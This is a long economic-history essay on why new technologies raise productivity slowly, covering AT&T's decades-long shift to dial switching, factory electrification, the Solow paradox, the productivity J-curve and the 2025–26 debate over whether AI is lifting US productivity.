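Two well-documented American cases show the years of rebuilding that a short trial misses. Automatic switches replaced telephone operators, and electric motors replaced the steam engines that drove factory machines. Both changes took decades. The motors displaced engines more than workers, but economists often cite them to argue that a new technology pays only after firms reorganise around it.

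### Ninety years to replace the operator

Early telephones had no dial. A caller lifted the receiver and asked an operator for a number, and the operator joined the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard, a job known as call switching. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that switched calls automatically, supposedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting Strowger's calls.

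Feigenbaum and Gross trace how dial service then spread at AT&T, whose Bell System of regional companies came to serve about four in five American telephones. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, thirty years after the invention. Dial reached 32% of the Bell System's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, closed in June 1978.

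AT&T had a lot to gain from automatic switching. In the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators. In 1917 its engineers estimated that automatic switching would cut the number of operators it needed by 70–80%.

The usual explanations for not automating do not fit AT&T. It had capable managers, access to capital, and the scale to spread development costs. Its staff knew the technology, having inspected Strowger switches at other companies' exchanges in 1904 and run their own tests almost continuously from 1907. It also owned the factory that made its equipment, so no outside supplier could overcharge it.

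Part of the delay was technical. In AT&T's pilot tests in the early 1900s, automatic equipment neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. The machines needed about another decade to match operators in speed and accuracy. So AT&T had no clear profit to gain from automating for most of the first 28 years, but this doesn't explain the remaining 61 years.

### The integral task

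Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with nearly every other activity in the firm. Their model shows why such a task is hard to automate by itself. A firm carries out *n* activities, such as billing and customer service, and each activity needs a task of its own plus the integral task. Automating either task lowers the cost of the activity by *α*/2. If the firm does both tasks the same way, by hand or by machine, they fit together better, and the cost falls by a further *β*. Leaving out a multiplier that applies to every case, one activity costs:

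- 1 − *β* if the firm does both tasks by hand
- 1 − *α*/2 if it automates only the integral task
- 1 − *α* − *β* if it automates both

Suppose an activity costs $1 before any of these savings, *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.15. The activity costs 85 cents by hand, 90 cents with only the integral task automated, and 65 cents with everything automated. Automating the integral task alone would raise the firm's costs even if the machine were free, as it would whenever *β* is greater than *α*/2. To get down to 65 cents, a firm with ten activities has to pay for eleven changes instead of one. If it has too few customers to cover that, its best choice is to leave everything manual until the machines improve or the market grows. The invoice office had the same problem with two changes, because it gained only by installing software and reorganising together.

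### What had to change at the exchange

AT&T and its regional companies had designed the whole telephone service on the assumption that an operator would handle each call.

Automatic switches required new wiring and sometimes a new building. Large cities had many exchanges and converted them one at a time, so engineers also had to develop semi-mechanical switchboards to connect the automatic exchanges with the manual ones.

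Telephone numbers were a less obvious obstacle. In a city with several exchanges, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. A dial with ten numbered positions could not send a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange's name. Every subscriber then needed a new handset and directory.

Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers in an emergency. Exchanges passed these duties to other staff once they had automatic switches, which suggests that the links between switching and the rest of the business, rather than these duties, made operators hard to replace.

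Telephone companies had to change their prices because operators' wages rose with the number of calls, while most of the cost of an automatic switch was fixed. They needed new cost accounts, and a regulator had to approve the new prices. They also had to hire maintenance staff and find temporary operators for the months before automation eliminated the jobs.

AT&T's head office had to win over the managers of its regional companies, who doubted that the machines were reliable or would save money. Telephone companies used newspapers, radio, cinema previews and demonstrations to teach customers to dial, and some customers resented doing the operator's work. After several years of planning and installation, technicians made the final change in a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, by cutting the wires to the old switchboard and connecting the new equipment.

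Feigenbaum and Gross looked for signs of this reorganisation in the census. They dated the change to dial in 688 cities, using an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They compared the telephone workforce before and after the change in cities of up to 100,000 people, using cities that had not yet changed as the control group. The number of operators fell by about 36% (they describe it as nearly 50%, but their estimate is a drop of 0.44 in the logarithm). The numbers of clerks, mechanics and managers rose by roughly 7–11%, and electrical engineers replaced some electricians. This supports their account, though the increases started from small numbers and the census does not record changes to billing or numbering.

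### Why small exchanges waited longest

By 1917 AT&T was recommending automatic switching, but only for large cities with several exchanges. City size remained the best predictor of when a city got its first dial exchange.

| First dial exchange | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 117,000 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 44,000 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,000 |
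| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Not by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service. The share was 79% for the next fifty, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

The threshold model, in which larger offices automate first because they can spread a fixed cost, predicts this order. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that large telephone networks had a stronger reason to automate first. A network of *Q* telephones has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 1,000 telephones have about half a million and 45,000 have more than a billion. If the cost of manual switching rises in proportion to the number of possible connections, a network ten times as large costs about a hundred times as much to run by hand.

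Suppose automatic switching costs $50,000 a year and saves one cent a year per possible connection. It would then pay for itself only in networks of more than about 3,200 telephones. In a town with 1,000 telephones it would save only $5,000 a year, so it would not be worth installing until its cost fell to a tenth of the original level. If the saving rose only in proportion to the number of telephones, the cost would have to fall to about a third. If the cost halves every ten years, that takes 33 years in the first case and 17 in the second. Many Americans lived in such places, since 43.5% of the population was rural in 1940. Santa Catalina Island had about 2,000 people when its exchange closed.

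The size pattern is well established, but its explanation is less certain. Most possible connections are never used, so the cost of manual switching may have risen more slowly than the formula implies. Industry totals support this possibility. Between 1902 and 1917, before the Bell System had a dial exchange, calls rose more than fourfold while employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. These totals combine cities with villages, so switching could still have become harder in the biggest cities.

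Independent telephone companies also automated some small rural exchanges with Strowger switches, decades before most Bell exchanges changed. These companies had trouble providing operators around the clock, and the switches let them offer service at night.

### Whether monopoly was to blame

AT&T was a monopoly for most of this period, and regulators limited its return on capital. An economist who trusts market selection could say the delay is unsurprising, because no rival could punish AT&T for being slow and regulators might have taken away whatever it saved.

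Feigenbaum and Gross reply that this kind of regulation encouraged spending on machines. Suppose a regulator lets a company earn 8% a year on its capital. Buying another $1 million of switches then raises its permitted profit by $80,000, while running the old switchboard more cheaply doesn't raise it at all. Newspapers of the time often reported that telephone companies had asked to raise prices to pay for dial equipment. If regulators fixed the profit margin, AT&T could increase its total profit only by growing, and the manual switchboard was the main obstacle to growth.

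Feigenbaum and Gross add that other countries took about as long to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did so in 1912 and 1991. These comparisons suggest that American regulation was not the cause, but competition might still have made a difference, because state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries. Feigenbaum and Gross concede that they cannot settle this. They suspect that competitors would have split the market and left each company with less volume to justify the machines, and they cite a study which found that cement plants were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns where they faced more competition.

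### From one shaft to many motors

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned a long iron or steel shaft that ran under the ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts and then to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft regardless of the order of the work, that the whole system turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and that a breakdown could stop an entire factory.

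Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883. Early users mostly replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories began using group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Unit drive, with a separate motor on every machine, became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

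Energy savings alone barely justified electrifying a factory. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but energy made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, so this saved well under 1% of the total. Unit drive saved more energy but needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand.

The larger gain came from removing the shafts, which let factories arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, put lights where belts had been and keep buildings cleaner. They could extend a building without redesigning its power system, and a faulty motor stopped only one machine. New factories could be lighter and have a single floor because they had no heavy shafts to support. Manufacturers reported at engineers' meetings around 1900 that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same workers, machines and floor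 space.

A 25% rise in output lowers the cost of labour, machines and space per unit by a fifth. If those make up half of total cost, total cost per unit falls by 10%, more than ten times what a factory could save on coal. The reports came from firms pleased enough with their motors to speak about them, so the average gain was probably lower. But a manager who compared the price of the motors only with the savings on coal would have missed most of the return. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said the company would have installed electric drive even if it used several times as much power.

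### Forty years of counting motors

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Devine's figures show that motors supplied more than half of the power for factory machinery by 1919, while output per unit of capital was still falling. Productivity rose sharply only in the following decade. Many of the motors in use in 1919 were still turning shafts, and most factories had barely begun the reorganisation that made motors worthwhile, so a researcher who counted motors that year would have wrongly concluded that most of the change was over.

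David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start mainly to old factories that still worked. An owner with a sound building full of shafts and belts had little reason to scrap it, just as the British soda makers kept their Leblanc plants. Unit drive became attractive when a firm built a new factory, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave many firms that chance.

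The switch to electric motors also required suitable machines, cheap electricity and engineering expertise. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors. Cheap electricity was also slow to arrive. In 1909, factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it from utilities, whose prices had fallen substantially after allowing for inflation. Some utilities also supplied expertise. Detroit Edison announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge.

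David and Wright calculate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a cause that most factories shared. Electrification is one possible cause, and industries that electrified more also used their capital better. But hourly wages, relative to prices, were also 50–70% higher than ten years earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. This gave firms a reason to use less labour whether or not they electrified. Assembly lines like Henry Ford's were spreading too. David and Wright argue that these changes reinforced one another, and the evidence does not show how much of the surge electric motors caused.

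According to Devine, the earlier change from water wheels to steam engines required far less redesign than electricity did, and manufacturers chose steam for its direct cost and because they could use it away from rivers and in any season. An owner could therefore judge a steam engine fairly well from its price and fuel bill. Even so, steam took decades to overtake water in American factories, so slow adoption does not prove that firms were reorganising.

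### Whether computers are like motors

Paul David made the history of electrification famous in 1990 by using it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article published shortly after his death, recalls his comparison of the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. Around 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. An observer at the time could have dismissed electricity as a disappointment, and David suggested that critics of computers were making the same mistake.

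Some economists object that the price of computing has fallen much faster than the price of electricity or motors did. A machine whose price falls by 20% a year costs about a tenth as much after ten years. Firms should then adopt it sooner, which makes a long delay harder to explain. They will also buy it for less and less valuable uses. An office that once bought computing only for jobs worth $100,000 a year will now buy it for jobs worth $10,000. On this view, low returns on the latest computers are to be expected, and waiting will not raise them.

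The gains from electrification were also easier to measure than those from computers. Factories made countable things such as cloth and bolts, while computers went largely to banks, insurers and offices, where output is hard to count. Some of the missing gains from computers may therefore already exist without appearing in the statistics, in which case the history of motors is the wrong explanation for them.

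David (2000) argues in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that these explanations are compatible, because a change of this size is likely to bring mismeasurement and disappointment as well as a long wait for supporting innovations. That may well be true, but it makes the comparison harder to test, since almost any pattern in the statistics would fit it. The history shows that a technology can take forty years to spread and still bring large gains, but it doesn't show that computers will follow the same course.

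### How far two cases can be trusted

AT&T's internal papers show that engineers tested switches for a decade before recommending them, and that dial service in large cities required a way to turn exchange names into numbers. An outsider who hadn't seen those papers might mistake the delay for inertia.

Even good company records can be wrong about why a firm automated. AT&T's staff wrote that rising wages and a shortage of suitable young women were pushing the company to automate, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities where more young women had jobs switched to dial any sooner. The shortage AT&T's managers noticed may have come from the company's own fast-growing demand for operators.

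The integral-task explanation is also harder to test than the effect of city size. There were thousands of cities to compare but only one AT&T, so nobody can observe how quickly the company would have moved if switching had been a self-contained task. Feigenbaum and Gross look for support in other cases where automation required wider changes. When the US Internal Revenue Service began using computers to process tax returns in the 1960s, it had to introduce a new taxpayer identification system and move work from local branches to central offices. Cranes could replace dockworkers only after shipping companies and ports had paid for containers, new ships and new docks.

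These examples show that AT&T was not unique, but they are not a random sample. Historians tend to study technologies that mattered in the end, and those that firms tried for years and then dropped leave fewer archives. In 1905 AT&T's managers had disappointing test results for a machine that would eventually replace most of their operators. Managers testing a machine that would never improve could have had much the same evidence.

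## Computers in the national productivity statistics

Electric motors eventually raised productivity enough to show in the figures for all of American manufacturing. By the 1980s American firms had spent billions of dollars on computers, but economists looking for a similar change found that national output per hour was growing more slowly than before.

### Solow's remark

In *Manufacturing Matters*, Stephen Cohen and John Zysman argued that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage. They added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because growth would depend on how effectively firms used the technology. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of the book, the MIT economist Robert Solow (1987) called this a cop-out. He argued that productivity growth had slowed everywhere during the supposed revolution,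 even in Japan, and wrote the sentence that made the problem famous: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists now call this the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.4 |
| 1979–1997 | 1.2 |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |

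The two earliest figures come from *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology, the one for 1995–2004 from Syverson (2026), and the last two from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour doubles in 21 years if it grows 3.4% a year, and in 58 years if it grows 1.2%. Total factor productivity growth also slowed, from 2.2% a year to 0.3% in 1979–1994.

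Productivity growth slowed around 1973, when few offices had a computer, so computers did not cause the slowdown. The puzzle was why growth stayed slow despite heavy spending on computers.

### How growth accounting treats a computer

Solow had himself helped to found growth accounting, the method that economists used to study the puzzle. They take the formula that links labour productivity to TFP, count computers separately from other capital, and treat whatever the inputs do not explain as growth in TFP. For computers the calculation is:

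contribution to growth = computers' share of national income × growth in computers per hour worked

Computers aren't paid a wage, so economists have to infer their share of income. They assume that each dollar of computers earns just enough to cover the cost of financing it and its loss of value. If financing costs 10% a year and a computer loses 30% of its value a year, each dollar of computers must earn 40 cents a year. If all the computers in the country are worth 2% of a year's output, their share of income is 0.8%. Even if the stock of computers grows 25% a year, it adds only 0.2 percentage points to growth, a tenth of the fall in growth after 1973.

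Oliner and Sichel (1994) made this calculation with real data in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*. Six years later, they said they had found no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations". The first explanation listed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) is also that computers were not "everywhere" in any sense that matters for growth. The computers in a 1987 office were easy to notice, but the building probably cost far more.

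The contribution grows with the stock of computers. If the stock were worth 5% of a year's output instead of 2%, the contribution in the example would be 0.5 points. Real investment in computers and peripherals more than quadrupled in the second half of the 1990s, and productivity growth rose by about one percentage point. Oliner and Sichel's later paper, as Meade summarises it, attributed two thirds of the rise in productivity growth to information technology. Part of this came from firms using the technology, and part from the computer industry learning to make better machines for less money. The second part does not show whether an office that bought a computer gained from it.

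Growth accounting also cannot test whether computers were a good investment, because it assumes that they earned a normal return. If they earned twice that, as Lichtenberg's finding of excess returns suggests they might have, their contribution in the first example would be 0.4 points, and the extra 0.2 would appear as TFP growth. If firms wasted the money, growth accounting would overstate the computers' contribution. Large private profits or losses on a small stock of machines are therefore hard to see in national figures.

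### Four explanations from 1993

In a 1993 review of the research, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson listed four possible reasons for the paradox: mismanagement, redistribution between firms, mismeasurement and lags. Each can be tested against the boom that followed.

Mismanagement would mean that computers were unprofitable and managers bought them anyway, because they were fashionable or because nobody checked the results. Of the four explanations, this one most undermines the idea that firms respond to profit. If it had been the main cause, buying many more computers should have slowed productivity growth further, but growth sped up. Some managers may still have bought badly, since an average can include many purchases like MacroMed's first machines, but the faster growth is hard to reconcile with waste on a national scale.

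Redistribution would mean that computers raise the profits of the firm that buys them without adding to total output. If the invoice office uses software to win its rivals' best customers, the office gains but the country processes the same number of invoices. This would explain why researchers found high returns in company data and none in national data. But redistribution cannot raise national productivity, so it cannot have been the main effect of computers by the late 1990s, when productivity growth picked up. It probably still describes some uses, such as software that places advertisements.

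Mismeasurement is a more likely explanation, because many computers went to banks and offices, whose output is hard to measure. But it can explain the slowdown only if the error grew. Suppose services are half the economy and the statistics understate their growth by 1 point a year. Measured national growth is then half a point too low both before and after 1973. The error in services would have to rise from 1 point to 5.4 to explain a slowdown of 2.2 points. Growth also recovered after 1995, although services were still hard to measure.

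Two explanations fit the later record best, and they fit it equally well. The first is a lag. Firms needed time to learn what computers were good for and to reorganise, as factories did with electric motors, and the gains followed. The end of the boom after 2004 is consistent with this, because a reorganisation raises the level of productivity once and growth then returns to normal. The second is Oliner and Sichel's account, which involves no delay. Computers were profitable from the start, but there were too few of them to affect the national statistics much.

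### Factories that used computers and shrank

By the 2000s many economists considered the paradox solved. *Return of the Solow Paradox* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) tested that view on American manufacturing industries that use computers, rather than the industry that makes them. If computers were raising productivity, it should have grown faster in the industries that relied on them heavily.

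On some measures, productivity grew faster in manufacturing industries that used computers heavily than in the rest of manufacturing, but not after the late 1990s. Their output also fell unexpectedly relative to the rest of manufacturing. Where their productivity rose, it was because employment fell even faster than output. For example, an industry that loses 10% of its output and 15% of its jobs raises its output per worker by about 6%.

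One possible explanation is so-so automation, which saves too little to bring in new sales. Another is that the industries lost customers for some other reason, such as cheaper imports, and cut jobs in response. It is hard to tell these explanations apart by comparing industries. The study also leaves out shops, banks and offices, where many of the computers went. Still, it casts doubt on the view that the 1990s settled the matter, because the lag explanation predicts that heavy users of computers should end up ahead.

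### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson later combined lags and mismeasurement in one model with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The model starts from complementary investments such as training and process redesign. National accounts mostly record these as running costs, even though they create lasting assets.

1. The firm has 100 staff who produce $10 million a year, or $100,000 each.
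2. For three years, it moves five of them to building new processes around a new technology. The other 95 produce $9.5 million. The firm still pays 100 people, so measured output per worker falls by 5%, to $95,000.
3. The five have been producing too. Each year they add $500,000 to the value of the firm's processes, but this appears nowhere as output. Had they spent the time building an extension to the office, the accounts would have recorded it as investment and shown no fall.
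4. After three years the five go back to ordinary work. The firm now owns unrecorded processes worth $1.5 million, which bring in 20% a year, or $300,000. Output rises to $10.3 million.

Measured output per worker jumps by 8.4% in the fourth year, from $95,000 to $103,000. Properly counted, it rises by 3%, from $100,000. Measured TFP is also wrong in the later years, because the statistics leave out $1.5 million of the capital the firm is using, and the extra output shows up as greater efficiency. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its old level, roughly in the shape of a J.

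The example values the new processes at what they cost. The economists justify this, in a passage quoted in *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019), by saying that the last dollar spent on hidden assets produces a dollar's worth of them. This holds only if firms invest sensibly. If the five people spend three years on a redesign that fails, the measured fall of 5% is a real loss.

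For a whole economy, the size of the error depends on how fast the hidden investment is growing. Leaving out a small term:

error in TFP growth = hidden investment's share of output × (growth of hidden investment − growth of recorded capital)

If hidden investment is 5% of output and grows by 20% a year while recorded capital grows by 4%, official TFP growth is 0.8 percentage points too low. If hidden investment then stops growing, official TFP growth is 0.2 percentage points too high. Official statistics can therefore understate TFP growth sharply at first, then overstate it slightly for a long time.

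Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate assets that nobody records. If investors value a company at $3 more for each extra dollar of software it owns, the method attributes the other $2 to hidden assets that came with the software. After correction for the hidden assets that go with computer hardware and software, American TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Spread over twenty years, that gap would be about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

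### Whether a hidden asset can explain anything

On this theory, slow productivity growth means that firms are building hidden assets and fast growth means that they are using them, so a critic can fairly ask what result would count against it. Syverson partly concedes this when he writes that even persistently slow growth, with AI in wide use, would not show that AI has no effect. Solow had earlier criticized Cohen and Zysman for much the same reasoning.

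The stock-market method gives numerical estimates of hidden assets, but other things can also raise a company's share price. Investors may expect the company to face little competition, or they may be too optimistic. Under this method, a software company with a monopoly would look like one with excellent training.

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied this approach to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020. When they corrected for software, research and organisational capital together, they found that official figures understated American TFP growth by up to 1.6 points. The understatement was much smaller in Europe and Japan, where productivity growth also slowed, so most of the slowdown there needs another explanation.

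In some countries, investors valued a dollar of software or research at less than a dollar, which would suggest that firms wasted some of the money. Bounfour and colleagues treated these values as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. This weakens the study because it rules out in advance the possibility that firms in a country destroyed value by investing. Bounfour and colleagues also had only industry averages for software, so they assumed that every company in an industry owned software in the same proportion to its assets.

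The theory is easier to test inside firms, because training and redesign show up in staff time and the dip and the recovery should both appear in the same firm. Studies of single plants have looked for this pattern.

### AI and the faster growth of 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has picked up again, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason. On December 8, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour outside farming had grown at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew at the same rate, while hours did not change. The rise within the quarter was about 1.2%, which would add up to 4.9% if repeated for four quarters. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

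A single quarter's figure is unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%. In March 2026 the Bureau had raised its productivity figures for much of 2024 and 2025 without changing output, because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than in the years just before but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

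*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes a February 2026 newspaper article in which Brynjolfsson argued that AI was starting to raise productivity. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and argued that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". He said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm the trend. *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, in Used Car News, reports official figures of 2.8% growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, and 2.2% growth between the two years' averages. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics saw a sign of AI in the information and communication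 industries, where output was rising while employment fell.

Philip Luck, of the Washington think tank CSIS, thinks that firms were mostly correcting their staffing. Many kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let the number fall. Output per hour then rises without any new technology. In CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he offers several pieces of evidence:

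- Compared with 2013–2019, output has grown at about the same pace and labour input about 1.3 points a year more slowly. In the boom of 1995–2000, output itself sped up, from about 3% a year to 5%.
- The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, when labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.
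- Luck tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries sped up or reduced their hours. How many surplus workers an industry had kept did predict where hours fell.

The comparison between industries is the strongest of these, but the detailed productivity data stop in 2024. AI agents spread mostly after that, so the comparison is better evidence about the start of the speed-up than about 2026. Firms also have a limited number of surplus staff. If productivity has grown about one percentage point a year faster than its old trend since 2022, and surplus staff explain all of it, firms must have started with about 4% more labour than they needed. Each further year of fast growth would require a larger starting surplus and so make Luck's explanation less likely.

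Syverson, who helped to devise the J-curve, is more cautious about it than Brynjolfsson. Productivity growth sped up in mid-2022, when spending on AI was still small, so AI is unlikely to have been the only cause at the start. Unusually many people were changing jobs and founding businesses then, which may have helped. Syverson also compared sectors up to 2025 and found that productivity had improved more in those using more AI, but the relation was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. The relation is more than twice as strong without retail, which improved a lot with little AI, though Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky.

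Syverson puts productivity growth at 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022, a difference that adds up to about 3% over four years. Suppose AI makes people 15% more productive at the tasks they use it for. To explain the difference, those tasks would have to fill roughly a fifth of all working hours, and every hour saved would have to go into useful output. That may be possible by late 2026, but it was not in 2023. Such early gains are also hard to reconcile with the J-curve research, which found that statistics could understate the productivity growth from earlier technologies for well over a decade. AI may be quicker because it runs on computers and networks that firms already own. But if firms are still in the building phase, as the earlier cases suggest, the recent faster growth has some other cause and most of AI's contribution is yet to appear.

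The answer matters for the federal budget. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office began to assume that AI will raise productivity, and Luck calculates that federal borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the recent productivity gain from slower growth in hours worked proved temporary. If Luck is right, productivity growth should fall when firms have used up their surplus and start hiring again. If Brynjolfsson is right, it should stay high through a period of normal hiring, and the detailed industry figures for 2025 and 2026 should show faster productivity growth in the industries that use AI most.

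## Company accounts before and after adoption

Company accounts, unlike national figures, can show whether the firms that bought a technology did better than those that did not. A researcher who knows what each firm spent on computers and what it produced can follow thousands of firms for years. The comparison is difficult because firms choose whether to buy, and those that do are rarely typical.

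### From accounts to a rate of return

Most of these studies start from a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to what the firm uses:

log(output) = *α* × log(computers) + *β* × log(other capital) + *γ* × log(labour) + everything else

If *α* is 0.01, a firm with 10% more computers than another, but the same staff and other equipment, produces about 0.1% more. For a firm with $100 million of output and $2 million of computers, an extra $200,000 of computers goes with an extra $100,000 of output a year, a return of 50%.

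An early study of this kind, *Is Information Systems Spending Productive*, covered 367 American firms between 1987 and 1991 and estimated that computers earned a gross return, before subtracting their loss of value, of more than 50% a year. If a computer has to earn 40% a year to break even, as in the growth-accounting example, a gross return of 50% leaves a profit of ten cents a year for each dollar invested.

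The weak point is "everything else", which covers whatever the accounts leave out, such as good managers, loyal customers and luck. Suppose well-run invoice offices earn $1.1 million a year each and other offices earn $1 million. Only the well-run offices buy the software, and it has no effect on earnings. A year later, a researcher would still find that offices with the software earn 10% more. In the early study, the return on computers was highest in firms whose shareholders were already doing best. Perhaps good firms use computers better, or perhaps they would have done well without them.

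Comparing each office with itself before and after it buys the software removes the fixed advantage of being well run, but it cannot separate the software's effect from that of a big customer won in the same year. Researchers can also control for factors such as management and skills, but only if somebody has recorded them. A third method uses what economists call an instrument, something that pushed some firms to adopt and affected their results in no other way. This can work well, but the result applies only to firms that adopted because of the push.

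### Computers over one year and over seven

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, compared changes within 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost to own, which is a normal return. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. An earlier draft with 600 firms, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, estimated the long-run return at two to five times the short-run return.

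Their explanation is that firms use those years to train people and reorganise work. The long-run figure therefore measures the combined effect of the computers and the reorganisation, although only the computers appear in the equation. If the whole package costs about five times as much as the computers, a fivefold gain is roughly a normal return on the package. The invoice office likewise earns 100% on the supplier's quote but 20% on everything it has to spend. So the high returns of the early 1990s need not mean that firms were missing easy profits.

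Another possible explanation is that records of computer equipment contain errors, which distort estimates most over short periods. If firms' computer stocks typically grow at rates 10 percentage points apart, and errors in the recorded one-year change are just as large, half of the variation in the data is noise and the estimated effect of computers is half its true size. Over seven years the true differences add up to 70 points while the errors stay at 10, so the estimate is nearly right. Errors of that size would double the apparent return even if no firm reorganised. A nearly fivefold rise would require errors twice as large as the true one-year differences. Noise probably accounts for some of the rise, but only very bad records could account for all of it.

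Comparisons over longer periods also leave more time for self-selection to affect the results. Over seven years, a firm with a popular product will hire more people, buy more computers and sell more, and the equation's estimate of the computers' effect will include some of the product's success.

### Reading hidden assets from share prices

Organisational capital is the lasting value of a firm's routines, management practices and division of work. The new working rules at MacroMed, the medical manufacturer that moved its machines to a new site, were very valuable to the company, but an accountant would have recorded the cost of developing them as wages.

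Nobody sells such assets separately, so researchers mostly infer their value from share prices, as in the J-curve research. Cummins (2005), in *A New Approach to the Valuation of Intangible Capital*, describes the method as subtracting tangible assets from market value, provided that shareholders value the firm correctly. Brynjolfsson and Yang, in *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, used eight years of data on more than 1,000 American firms and found that an extra dollar of computers was associated with up to ten dollars of extra market value. They found no similar relationship for other kinds of capital.

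Brynjolfsson and Yang interpret the other nine dollars as the value of what the company built around the computers. If building it also cost about nine dollars, the ten-to-one ratio is not a sign of neglected profit.

Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, linked the high valuations to firms that organised work in particular ways, which gives some support to this reading. If computers alone raised share prices, they should have done so in firms organised differently too. The paper built on a study by Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, which found that certain organisational practices, combined with investment in computing, went with significant increases in productivity in the late 1980s and early 1990s. These practices mostly gave staff more training and more decisions to make.

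But the causation could run the other way. A company whose shares have risen can raise money cheaply and spend some of it on computers. Or a talented founder may produce both a high share price and an interest in new technology. Measuring the computers a year before the share price rules out only the simplest versions of these explanations, since investors and managers can both see a good year coming.

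The subtraction also assumes that share prices reflect what firms are really worth. American shares were so cheap around 1980 that the method would have given firms' hidden assets a negative value. At the other extreme, Yu and colleagues cite the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would rename itself NewBird AI. The method would count that sudden rise as a large gain in organisational capital.

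In *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital*, Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2019) found that AI was associated with high market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity. They take this as a sign that investors expect large returns later, which may be true, but a bubble would look the same for the first few years. They also estimated that hidden assets related to information technology made up about 25% of firms' total assets by 2016, and that a small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share. Yu and colleagues find that technology companies with more AI had market valuations 13–15% higher than their own record would predict. The premium mostly disappears when they compare companies in the same sector and year, which suggests that investors were rewarding the sector rather than individual adopters.

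### American owners and British computers

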